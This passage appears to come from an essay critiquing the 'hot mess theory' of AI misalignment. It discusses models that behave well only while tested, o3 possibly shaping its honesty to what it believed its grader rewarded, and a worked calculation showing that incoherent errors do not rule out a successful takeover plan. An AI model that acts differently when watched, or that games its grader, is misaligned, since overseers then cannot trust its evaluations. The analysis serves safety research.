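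A model that behaved well only during tests would be hard to detect too. The authors reply that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But it would count as biased only if the measurements included situations in which it misbehaves. For example, if the late version of o3 had always believed that its grader rewarded honesty, tests would have found few broken promises to analyse.

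The 2023 version of the hot mess theory went further, suggesting that building very capable AI was unlikely to produce superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal. A critic responding to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on LessWrong objects that this assumes agents can harm only those less coherent than themselves. People have conflicting and changeable goals, yet they have driven many simpler, more single-minded animals to extinction. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub proposes asking instead how much a system influences its surroundings.

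The formula for error incoherence gives another reason not to treat a high value as protection against takeover. Suppose that two agents each attempt a 100-step plan that fails if any step fails, and that their errors are random. If an agent fails at a step with probability p, its error is p and its bias² is p², so its error incoherence is (p − p²) ÷ p = 1 − p.

| Chance of failing at each step | Error incoherence | Chance of completing the plan |
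|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |

The agent with the more incoherent errors is much more likely to complete the plan, because it makes fewer of them.
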